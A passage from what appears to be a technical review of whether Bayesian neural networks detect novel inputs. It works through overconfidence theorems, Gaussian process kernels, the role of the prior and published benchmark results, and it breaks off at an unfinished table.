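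averaged probability ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Far from the data, each sampled network's logit is roughly a slope multiplied by the distance d. If the slopes have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 across samples, then m = 2d and v = d². For large d the 1 under the square root no longer matters, and the distance cancels:

2d / √(πd²/8) = 2 / √(π/8) ≈ 3.19

The sigmoid of 3.19 is about 0.96. With a standard deviation of 2, v = 4d² and the limit is sigmoid(1.60), or about 0.83. A network with a single slope of 2 has no variance, so its confidence tends to 1.

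| Distance d | Single network | v = d² | v = 4d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to each sampled network separately, so far from the data each network assigns almost all its probability to one class. The average probability therefore approaches the share of samples with a positive slope. For Gaussian slopes that share is 97.7 per cent when the standard deviation is 1 and 84.1 per cent when it is 2 (the formula gives slightly lower figures because it is an approximation). Since the individual networks have almost no entropy, almost all the entropy of the average is mutual information between label and weights. It is about 0.11 nats in the first case and 0.44 in the second, out of a maximum of 0.693.

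A limit below 1 may still be far above 0.5. In the table, confidence also rises with distance, so an input at d = 10 gets a more confident prediction than one at d = 1. Low confidence can identify the distant input only if familiar inputs have higher confidence, which is difficult when the limit is 0.96.

How low the limit is depends on the variance. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough for a guarantee, with confidence far from the data at most

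sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ_min/8))

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean last-layer weights, and λ_min is the variance in the direction where those weights vary least. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and λ_min = 1, the bound is again 0.96. But a large training set can make λ_min very small by determining the weights precisely in some direction. In the linear model whose second input never varied, the posterior variance of w₁ was 0.0099. With λ_min at that value and ‖μ‖ still 2, the bound is indistinguishable from 1. The actual confidence may be lower, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is.

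As Kristiadi and colleagues note, the theorem does not require the Gaussian to come from Bayes' rule, so any Gaussian with enough variance in every direction would have the same effect. Their experiments used the Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the MAP solution. They proved that, with this approximation, a wider weight prior lowers confidence. As the prior variance shrinks to zero, confidence returns to that of the ordinary network. A very wide prior would also lower confidence on familiar inputs, so they chose the prior variance that best balanced accurate, confident predictions on held-out familiar images against high entropy on images of random noise.

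They then tested the networks on random noise with its pixel values multiplied by 100, far outside the range of any real image. For a classifier of two CIFAR-10 classes, the ordinary network averaged 98.9 per cent confidence on this noise and had an AUROC of 0.11, much worse than guessing. With a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, confidence fell to 50.6 per cent and the AUROC rose to 0.995.

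With more classes, putting a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights was not always enough. On noise multiplied by 2,000, a ten-class digit classifier with this method still had a confidence of 99.9 per cent and an AUROC of 0.10. A version with correlated Gaussians over the weights of every layer had a confidence of 55.6 per cent and an AUROC of 0.97. On real images the improvements were much smaller. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown photographs of house numbers, the ordinary network's AUROC was 0.958. The last-layer method raised it to 0.964, and the all-layer version lowered it to 0.948. The large gains came on noise scaled up thousands of times, which resembles the inputs in the theorem but not real novel photographs.

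### An extension that restores full uncertainty

The limit stays above 0.5 because the logit's mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proposed a way to make the standard deviation grow faster in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*.

They begin with ReLU neurons on a line. A neuron that switches on at position c outputs x − c when x is greater than c, and zero otherwise. Give each neuron an independent random weight with mean zero. Each active neuron then adds an amount proportional to (x − c)² to the variance at x. With a finite number of neurons, none are left to switch on after x passes the last one, and the variance grows only as x². With infinitely many, spaced evenly from zero onwards and with suitably scaled weights, new ones keep switching on, and the total is proportional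 to

∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

The sum of these infinitely many neurons is a Gaussian process with cubic variance. Kristiadi and colleagues add a matching set facing the other way, average over the input dimensions, and add the result to the logits of an already trained Bayesian network. Because this random function has mean zero, the mean logits do not change. The ratio inside the sigmoid now shrinks like 1/√d. In the example with m = 2d and v = d², if the extension adds d³ to the variance, confidence is 0.72 at d = 10 and 0.58 at d = 100, and it tends to 0.5 as d grows. With C classes, the probability of each tends to 1/C, which is maximum uncertainty.

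Once the inputs are centred and scaled so that the training data lie near zero, the extra variance depends only on an input's distance from zero, not on the training labels. The method in effect builds a distance measure into the prior.

It also adds very little near the data, where most realistic novel inputs lie. To change this, Kristiadi and colleagues applied the same construction to the network's hidden layers, since an image may be close to the training data in pixel values but far from them in the network's features. They set the amount of extra variance using either familiar validation images alone or those images together with artificial noise images. The table gives each detector's false positive rate at a 95 per cent true positive rate, averaged over five novel datasets. Lower is better.

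| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Gaussian over last layer | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| With extension, familiar images only | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| With extension, noise images as well | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The extension makes a large difference for handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, almost all of the improvement over the last-layer method comes from tuning with noise images, which serve as examples of what novel inputs might look like. This tuning slightly worsens the match between confidence and accuracy on familiar images.

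### Small training sets

If disagreement comes from what the data leave undetermined, it should be most useful when there are few data. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this with training sets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. They compared five scores from Bayesian networks with four from ordinary ones. Each Bayesian score used 500 weight samples, and each task used four novel datasets.

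The simplest comparison is between the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and that of the posterior predictive. With 500 training digits, the average AUROC over the four novel datasets was 0.47 for the ordinary network and 0.86 for the Bayesian one. With 1,000 digits it was 0.73 and 0.92, and with 5,000 it was 0.79 and 0.96. The Bayesian advantage shrank as the training set grew.

Part of the Bayesian network's early advantage in detection may come from better classification. With 500 digits, it labelled 92.6 per cent of familiar test images correctly, compared with 84.2 per cent for the ordinary network. With 5,000 digits, the accuracies were close, at 97.9 and 97.0 per cent, but a substantial gap in detection remained. This remaining gap is better evidence for the Bayesian method, though the comparison involves only one ordinary network design.

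The Bayesian network's advantage almost disappeared on CIFAR-10. Raina and Schmah started both networks from weights pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and the Bayesian network's prior also used those weights. The average AUROC was 0.905 for the ordinary network's entropy and 0.912 for the Bayesian network's. Mutual information, the score that isolates disagreement between samples, reached only 0.687, although it had been about as good as predictive entropy on MNIST.

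Raina and Schmah attribute the poor result to the prior. They had used a mixture of a narrow and a wider Gaussian for the digits, and a single Gaussian per weight for CIFAR-10. Their explanation may be right, but the two experiments also differed in their images, architecture and pretraining, so we can't conclude from them that the prior was responsible.

Raina and Schmah got the best scores in their study by averaging the logits over the 500 samples and applying scores designed for ordinary networks, which don't directly measure disagreement. One of these, the size of the largest logit, had the highest average AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 0.926, against 0.907 for the same score from an ordinary network. Disagreement can lower this score, because if half the samples give a class a logit of 10 and half give it −10, the average is 0. But the average is also 0 if every sample gives 0, so a low score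 doesn't show that the samples disagree. These results are stronger evidence that averaging over weights helps than that disagreement is the reason.

### What the successes have in common

Wilson and Izmailov's condition that the posterior must not be sharply peaked fits the evidence from small training sets. With more data, the largest improvements came from deliberately widening the distribution. Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images to choose the prior variance, and their extension adds variance that no amount of training data from the usual region would remove. The dropout demonstrations are harder to classify because their spread depends jointly on the dropout rate, weight decay and activation function.

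Miani's thesis divides small changes to the trained weights into those that alter the predictions on the training data and those that, to a first approximation, do not. It proposes a distribution over weights with zero variance in the first set of directions and a variance of 1 in the second. Samples from this distribution therefore agree on the training data and can disagree only on other inputs. Miani reports state-of-the-art detection of novel inputs for large models with this method.

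In the linear model trained only on points where x₂ = 0, this distribution gives w₂ a variance of 1 and w₁ a variance of 0. The input (1, 3) still stands out because the predictions there have a standard deviation of 3. But at (30, 0) the standard deviation is 0, compared with 2.99 under the exact posterior, because all the samples predict the same straight line along x₂ = 0.

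## The case that the prior over functions decides, not Bayesian inference

Posterior samples can disagree about a novel input only if the prior gives some probability to functions that fit the training data and differ at that input. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) concluded that Bayesian inference has no built-in connection with novelty, and D'Angelo and Henning later expanded the argument. In their view, the prior over functions determines how uncertain a network is away from its training data. They also object to the habit of testing new approximations to the weight posterior on novelty benchmarks. If nobody knows how well the exact posterior would do on a benchmark, a high score cannot show that an approximation is close to it.

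### Two functions and a hidden bit

Their simplest example is a model with only two possible functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g and cover a limited range of inputs. Enough data rule out h, which removes the uncertainty everywhere, including at inputs far from any training point.

For example, let g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 1, with equal prior probabilities, noise of variance 1 and training inputs between 0 and 1. Each training point adds 0.5, on average, to the log odds in favour of g. After 20 points the log odds are about 10, so h has a posterior probability of about 0.00005. The standard deviation of the function's value is then about 0.007 at both x = 0.5 and x = 1,000.

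The inference here is exact and the conclusion is correct, since g is the true function. The uncertainty disappears because the prior excluded every function that matches g on the training range and differs from it elsewhere. Henning and colleagues therefore list two ingredients for detecting novel inputs in their workshop slides, epistemic uncertainty and a rich space of hypotheses. Neural networks can approximate almost any function, but it is unclear how much a given architecture and weight prior limit which functions get appreciable probability.

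Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with the opposite result. Every training input is 0, and its label is a coin flip. The label at input 1 equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training labels carry no information about the hidden bit, so the uncertainty at input 1 stays at log 2 (about 0.693 nats) no matter how many training points there are. Observing a single label at input 1 removes that uncertainty. Young also constructs a Gaussian process in which more data from the training distribution increase the epistemic uncertainty at a novel input.

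Both examples apply Bayes' rule exactly. Under the first prior, the function's values on the training inputs determine its value at a novel input, while under the second they are independent of it. The priors of real networks fall between these extremes. In one experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), detection got worse as the training set grew and the posterior narrowed, until it was little better than with a single MAP network.

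### When uncertainty follows the density of the inputs

There is a well-known case in which the uncertainty does behave as people hope. The posterior variance of a Gaussian process, given earlier in matrix form, can also be written as a sum over the training inputs:

variance at x = k(x, x) − [β₁(x) k(x, x₁) + … + βₙ(x) k(x, xₙ)]

The coefficients β₁(x), …, βₙ(x) are the entries of [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x). The labels do not appear, so for a fixed kernel the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. With the RBF kernel,

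k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

the first term is 1 at every input. The rest is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each training input, with a width set by the length scale l. Kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a probability density from a sample, also adds up bumps centred on the data points. D'Angelo and Henning therefore describe the epistemic uncertainty, loosely, as a constant minus the density of the training inputs. With a single training point, l = 1 and a noise variance of 0.02, the posterior variance is 0.02 at the training point, 0.64 at a distance of 1, 0.98 at a distance of 2 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3.

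The comparison with a density estimate is only approximate because the coefficients can be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that they never are. With training points at 0 and 1 and the same settings as above, the coefficient of the point at 0 is about −0.34 for a prediction at x = 2. The total reduction in variance is still positive.

A theorem gives a more exact relation. Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, studied the leverage score, which measures how much influence a data point has on a regression. Apart from a constant factor, this score is a Gaussian process's posterior variance, an identity that *Data-Driven Reachability analysis and Support set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (2021) writes out for polynomial models. The theorem covers a broad class of kernels that depend only on the difference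 x − x′. For Sobolev kernels, which are rougher than the RBF kernel, the variance inside the support is proportional, in the limit of weak regularisation, to

p(x)^(d/(2s) − 1)

where p(x) is the density of the training inputs, d is the number of input dimensions and s is the kernel's smoothness, which must exceed d/2. With d = 1 and s = 1 the exponent is −1/2, so the variance doubles where the density is four times lower. With d = 3 and s = 2 the exponent is −1/4, and the density has to be sixteen times lower for the variance to double.

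For Sobolev kernels, a second theorem by Pauwels and colleagues implies that the variance outside the support stays above a fixed positive level no matter how much data arrive. The theorem does not cover the RBF kernel, whose functions are so smooth that knowing one exactly on an interval determines it everywhere. With unlimited data from an interval, the variance would therefore shrink to zero outside it too, as in the two-function example. Many length scales away from the data, however, this would take far more training points than anyone could collect.

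### The kernel of a wide ReLU network

An infinitely wide ReLU network also corresponds to a Gaussian process, but with a different kernel. For one hidden layer, d input features, and both variance settings of the weight prior equal to 1, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = 1 + √(k₀(x, x) k₀(x′, x′)) × (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

where k₀(x, x′) = 1 + x·x′/d, and θ is the angle whose cosine is k₀(x, x′) / √(k₀(x, x) k₀(x′, x′)). Setting x′ = x makes θ zero and gives the prior variance:

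k(x, x) = 1.5 + ‖x‖² / 2d

The first term of the variance formula is therefore no longer constant. In two dimensions it is 1.5 at the origin, 3.5 at (2, 2) and 51.5 at (10, 10), before the network is trained on any data.

The covariance between the function's values at two inputs does not fall steadily with distance either, because it depends on the inputs' lengths and the angle between them. The values at (2, 2) and (10, 10), which lie in the same direction from the origin, have a correlation of 0.86 although the points are 11.3 apart. The values at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), which lie in opposite directions, have a correlation of 0.34 although the points are 5.7 apart.

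The next table gives the posterior standard deviation at four inputs, given two training points at (2, 2) and (−2, −2) and a noise variance of 0.02. The last column shows how much of the ReLU kernel's prior variance the data have removed.

| Input | Distance to nearest training point | RBF kernel, l = 1 | ReLU kernel | Prior variance removed (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 99% |
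| (0, 0) | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 76% |
| (2, −2) | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 52% |
| (10, 10) | 11.3 | 1.00 | 3.35 | 78% |

The ReLU kernel still ranks these four inputs sensibly, with the lowest uncertainty at the training point and the highest at the most distant input. But the data have removed more of the variance at (10, 10) than at (2, −2), which is much closer to the training point. The uncertainty at (10, 10) is high mainly because the prior variance there was large. D'Angelo and Henning show that the density argument does not apply to such a kernel, and say that anyone who relies on its uncertainty to detect novel inputs needs another justification. They do not prove that detection must fail.

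### Networks that behave like the RBF kernel

Changing the activation function can restore the RBF kernel's behaviour. With a cosine activation, the infinite-width kernel contains one term that depends only on the distance ‖x − x′‖ and another that depends on ‖x + x′‖. The second term quickly becomes negligible away from the origin. With the same settings as before, the prior variance is 1.57 at the origin and 1.50 at (2, 2), and it stays at 1.50 farther out.

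In an RBF network, each neuron outputs a Gaussian bump around a centre. If the centres have a Gaussian prior with variance σ_μ², the kernel is an RBF kernel multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the inputs move away from the origin. Henning and colleagues used σ_μ² = 100. With bumps of width 1, this factor reduces the variance from the bumps to about 61 per cent of its central value at a distance of 10 from the origin and to 0.03 per cent at a distance of 40. Few bumps have centres that far out, so the sampled functions are all nearly flat there and differ little. A very distant input can therefore get a confident prediction. Increasing σ_μ² moves the problem farther from the origin.

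Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, designed activation functions for a wider family of kernels with a similar fading factor. Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, then removed the fading by using activation functions that repeat forever. The derivation is short. Let a neuron compute √2 sin(wx + b), with its bias b spread uniformly between −π and π. For two inputs, the product of the neuron's outputs is

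2 sin(wx + b) sin(wx′ + b) = cos(w(x − x′)) − cos(w(x + x′) + 2b)

Averaging over b removes the last term, so the kernel is the average of cos(w(x − x′)) over the prior on w. It depends only on x − x′, so the prior variance is the same at every input. A Gaussian prior on w gives exactly the RBF kernel, and a Student-t prior gives the rougher Matérn kernels.

This supports a reply to D'Angelo and Henning that choosing a better prior is itself a Bayesian remedy. The prior is supposed to express beliefs, and it is reasonable to believe that knowledge fades with distance from the data. Meronen and colleagues report about the same accuracy on familiar data as with ordinary activation functions, without the overconfidence elsewhere. The reply is sound, and D'Angelo and Henning themselves recommend designing architectures with such kernels in mind. But accepting it means giving up the claim that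 a weight posterior reveals novel inputs simply because it is Bayesian. The designer has to decide how uncertainty should spread and how to measure distance. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, pursue the same aim by training the activation functions themselves to match a chosen distribution over functions.

### Clusters, rings and two weight priors

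D'Angelo and Henning tested the argument on problems small enough to plot. In the first, they drew 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They treated the task as regression, so the Gaussian process posteriors were exact. All the architectures they tried predicted well near the clusters. With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. The cosine network's uncertainty looked nearly the same, and so did the RBF network's, except that it faded towards the edges. The infinitely wide ReLU network's uncertainty did not follow the clusters.

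They then ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of finite width, using five chains of 5,000 steps each. Even at moderate widths, the pattern of uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinite network. This agreement is useful because the finite-width result depends on the sampler, while the infinite-width result has no sampling error but describes a network that nobody can build. However, the comparison is visual and includes no score for how well each network would detect novel inputs.

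The second dataset had 50 points in two concentric rings, one between radii 3 and 4 and the other between radii 8 and 9. The hole in the centre and the gap between the rings contain no data, although training points surround both. Only the RBF kernel and the RBF network were uncertain enough to reveal these empty regions. On the two-cluster data, ReLU classifiers sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also gave similar predictions to one another in some regions without training points. For classification, though, the posterior variance has no exact formula, so the density argument is only suggestive even for RBF-like networks.

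The prior over functions depends on the scale of the weights as well as the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning showed this by comparing weight priors with and without an adjustment for the layer's width. Without the adjustment, a sum over a layer of 100 neurons has 100 times the variance it has with it, and therefore ten times the standard deviation, so the sampled functions vary on a much larger scale. After training, this difference is visible in the gaps between data points but not where the data tightly constrain the function.

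### From the plane to images

The density argument weakens when the inputs are images. D'Angelo and Henning split MNIST into five tasks, each of which involved telling two digits apart, and used 1,000 training images per task so that they could compute the exact posterior. With an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain image from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, so no uncertainty threshold could separate digits from clothes perfectly. Because this result compares only the two most extreme images, it does not show how common such mistakes are.

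Their supplementary results do show this, and the ReLU network does less badly in them than the example suggests. The table gives averages over the five tasks. "Other digits" are the eight digits that a task left out.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, l = 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, l = 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, l = 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
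| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine, weight variance 1 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Cosine, weight variance 100 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The ReLU kernel, which no argument connects to density estimation, detected clothing slightly better than any of the RBF kernels and detected unfamiliar digits about as well. So a kernel's resemblance to a density estimate does not predict how well it detects novel images.

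D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons why the RBF kernel loses its advantage. A good density estimate needs narrow bumps, but 1,000 narrow bumps cover almost none of a space with 784 dimensions, one per pixel. Suppose two images differ by 0.1 at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They look similar, but the distance between them is 2.8, and with l = 1 their covariance is only 0.02. The model can therefore be as uncertain about a new digit as about a shoe. With l = 10 the covariance is 0.96, but the wider bumps also cover some of the clothing images. No length scale avoids both problems, because some clothing images are closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some test digits are. A distance based on what the images show might help, but someone would have to supply it.

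The ReLU kernel may score high on clothing because its prior variance grows with the squared length of the input vector, and pictures of clothing usually have more bright pixels than pictures of digits. If so, the score partly measures brightness. Rescaling all the images to the same length would test this guess.

Because no benchmark can cover every kind of novel input, D'Angelo and Henning also propose sampling inputs from the regions where the model is certain and checking whether they look like training data. Models with RBF-like uncertainty can pass this test in two-dimensional examples. On the digit tasks, the lowest-uncertainty points they found for the ReLU network in two-dimensional slices of the image space barely looked like digits.

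### The claimed trade-off

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation may conflict with high uncertainty on novel inputs. They fitted two Gaussian processes to 35 noisy observations of a sine wave, with inputs between 0 and 12.5. One used an RBF kernel, and the other used a periodic kernel, which gives probability only to functions that repeat.

The periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014 on test data, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, though the reported spreads of 0.008 and 0.016 are large relative to the difference. Its average log marginal likelihood was also higher, at −23.5 against −27.6, so the data were about 60 times as probable under the periodic prior. But the periodic model's uncertainty did not rise outside the training range. An input of 100 lies 15 periods beyond 5.75, so the model is as certain at 100 as at 5.75, which is in the middle of its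 data.

They support the example with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee on a model's error on new data from the training distribution. The bound is tighter when the training error is low and the posterior stays close to the prior. A prior restricted to plausible functions needs less revision to fit the data, so it tends to give a tighter bound. High uncertainty on novel inputs instead requires a prior broad enough to include many functions that fit the data but differ away from it.

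The periodic model is at fault only if the function is not periodic. If the function is periodic, the prediction at 100 is as reliable as the one at 5.75, and rejecting it because the input is unfamiliar would discard a correct answer. The posterior variance measures uncertainty about the function's value, and here there is little. If the wave dies out after 12.5, the prediction is wrong despite its low variance, and no observation inside the training range could have revealed the error. The example shows that predicting well and flagging unfamiliar inputs can conflict when a single number has to serve both purposes. It does not show that the posterior is miscalculated, or that the two aims are incompatible in general.

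In a related reply, *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) describes the same dilemma for detectors in general and proposes to resolve it by separating uncertainty about the label from uncertainty due to a mismatch between the training and test distributions. An input could then be clearly unfamiliar and still get a confident label, as a car in snow should. But the method keeps the network's weights fixed, so its measure of unfamiliarity does not come from a posterior over weights.

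### Evidence since 2025

Most recent experiments suggest that the choice of model matters more than whether the method is called Bayesian, though few of them isolate the effect of the prior. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods on two overlapping classes of points in a plane. Most of the data lay within about 30 units of the origin, and the novel inputs lay at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000. Two kinds of ensemble and a network with dropout, all using ReLU, had uncertainties of about zero at both distances. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel was more uncertain on the novel inputs than on familiar ones. This difference fits D'Angelo and Henning's account, but ensembles and dropout are also rough approximations to a posterior, so the prior may not be the only cause.

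The Gaussian process also had a weakness. Its uncertainty on novel inputs fell as the training set grew, because Grefsrud and colleagues estimated the kernel's overall variance from the data and the estimate shrank. The constant in "a constant minus the density" was therefore learned from familiar inputs. When they gave both classes identical distributions, the Gaussian process no longer showed high uncertainty on novel inputs. A plausible explanation is that a function equal to zero everywhere then fits the data well, so the estimated variance becomes very small, and so does the uncertainty far from the training data.

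In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) trained ReLU networks on the middle part of an oscillating curve and tested them on both ends. With 200 hidden units, neither Hamiltonian Monte Carlo nor a less computationally intensive approximation gave the expected rise in uncertainty. The intervals from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo almost never contained the true function. These results appear to strongly support D'Angelo and Henning, though Sheinkman and Wade suspect that their sampler explored the posterior poorly, in which case the exact posterior might be wider.

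In some experiments, uncertainty does rise away from the training data. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* reports a one-dimensional regression in which the range of predictions across posterior samples was 1.90 times as wide outside the training interval as inside it, which the paper describes as expected of a Bayesian posterior. Outside the interval, a second network with a restricted form of weight matrix had a range about twice as wide as the first network's (0.094 against 0.048). Uncertainty rose away from the same data in both networks, but the amount depended on how they represented their weights. Raina and Schmah's good results with small sets of digits are also compatible with the argument that the prior decides, which allows that some priors work well on some tasks.

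Some researchers now specify the prior over functions directly. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses the conditional variance of a Gaussian process to measure uncertainty in robot controllers that turn camera images and instructions into movements. This variance is zero at a set of reference inputs and approaches the prior variance far from them. The paper also cites direct comparisons in which single models with this kind of distance-based uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as deep ensembles.

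## The case that label uncertainty cannot answer whether an input is novel

A designer could address D'Angelo and Henning's criticism by choosing a prior under which uncertainty grows away from the data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels applies to an input, whereas detecting a novel input means judging where the input came from. Andrew Gordon Wilson co-wrote the paper; in 2020, he and Izmailov had argued for averaging over posterior samples.

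Their example is a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a photograph of an aeroplane. To do well in training, the network needs only features that separate cats from dogs, not features that separate either animal from an aeroplane. If the aeroplane happens to have some of the features that indicate a cat, the network may label it "cat" with high confidence, even though it looks like neither animal.

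Bayes' rule makes the mismatch explicit. If a share π of incoming inputs is novel, then

p(novel | x) / p(familiar | x) = π / (1 − π) × p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

This formula contains no labels. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the last ratio is the best possible score for detection. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more novel inputs at the same rate of false alarms. A classifier estimates p(y | x), which includes neither of the two densities. Epistemic uncertainty is a partial exception because it can depend on where the training inputs lie, as in a Gaussian process, but it contains no information about p(x | novel).

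The expectation that Li and colleagues criticize is still common. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) argues that mutual information can remain large on novel inputs because the training data do not constrain the model there, and treats this as a principled basis for detecting them. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, notes that researchers mostly use novelty detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty.

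### Missed novelties and false alarms

Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers, treating ImageNet's 1,000 classes as familiar. The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects from other classes), Textures and iNaturalist (plants and animals). They set each score's threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, then measured the share of novel images it also accepted. With the largest class probability as the score, that share averaged 66.5 per cent. It also averaged more than 60 per cent for three other scores computed from the logits, including entropy.

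The miss rates varied widely. With entropy as the score, one vision transformer missed 31 per cent of the textures, while a small convolutional network missed 86 per cent of ImageNet-OOD. A random score would miss 95 per cent, so most of these scores carried some information. If the scores for familiar and novel inputs both followed Gaussians with the same spread, a miss rate of 66.5 per cent would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.81. The tests used single networks, so the figures measure the weakness of label uncertainty in ordinary classifiers, not what a weight posterior would add.

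A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3 per cent accurate on familiar text. When its scores were used to detect unfamiliar inputs, they missed at least 95 per cent of sentence pairs taken from image captions, which is no better than guessing. But the same three labels still apply to the captions, so this is largely a covariate shift, and the model's confidence there may be justified. That confidence is a failure only if the purpose was to flag the change of source.

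The opposite error occurs when a familiar image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and a good classifier should be unsure of the label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images. Label uncertainty on them was well above the average for familiar images, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Better estimates of label uncertainty would not remove this error, because the uncertainty is correct.

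Sometimes novel and familiar inputs cannot be told apart by confidence. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks.

### Features that the network never learned

Trying to detect the dogs from a network's internal features instead of its output can also fail. In another experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95 per cent accuracy but gave dogs almost the same features as cats. A standard measure of distance from the training features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

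Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features, and detection improves. To estimate how much error remains, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, which a real detector could not do because it has no novel examples. Even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a large vision model pretrained on 142 million images, the classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was below 95%. A nonlinear classifier might separate some of the remaining images using the same features, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible.

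Real detectors did worse than this linear classifier, partly because they had no information about which features to use. Using novel examples to choose the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the distance measure by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

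Some reported failures result from benchmark errors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a different benchmark whose novel set wrongly included one of the training classes. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper nevertheless presents its findings as complementary to those of Li and colleagues, whose benchmarks it considers clean.

### Does more familiar data make novelty disappear?

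Mutual information is meant to avoid the problem of ambiguous images because it excludes uncertainty that all the posterior samples share, but it did not clearly do so in an experiment by Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026). They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80 per cent CIFAR-10 images and 20 per cent house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high predictive entropy, but their epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher than that of familiar images. Mutual information among M equally weighted networks also cannot exceed log M, which is 1.61 nats for five networks, whereas entropy over ten classes can reach 2.30 nats. This limit comes from the small number of networks and does not apply to an exact posterior.

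Li and colleagues' main argument against Bayesian methods concerns the posterior itself. They reason that as familiar data accumulate, the posterior contracts and epistemic uncertainty falls, vanishing in the limit of unlimited data. If epistemic uncertainty measured novelty, no input would then be novel. Yet a classifier trained on a billion images of cats and dogs can still receive a novel input, such as a photograph of an aeroplane.

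They illustrate this with the experiment mentioned earlier, in which detection fell towards the level of the MAP solution as the training set grew. They froze the features of a network trained on ImageNet, trained a new last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation for the posterior over that layer's weights.

More data does not make every model certain. Data narrow the posterior only in the directions they constrain, so no number of labels from the familiar region reduces the uncertainty about Young's hidden bit. The argument applies best to last-layer models with fixed features, because they have relatively few weights and a large training set usually varies at least slightly in most directions of their feature space.

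Even there, detection does not necessarily get worse as uncertainty falls. One example is a linear model with two fixed features, where the noise and the prior on each weight have variance 1. Among familiar inputs, the first feature has a typical size of 1 and the second 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. After n training points, the posterior variances of the weights are 1/(1 + n) and 1/(1 + 0.01n). The table gives the standard deviation of the function's value at a familiar and a novel input.

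| Training points | Familiar input (1, 0.1) | Novel input (1, 3) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
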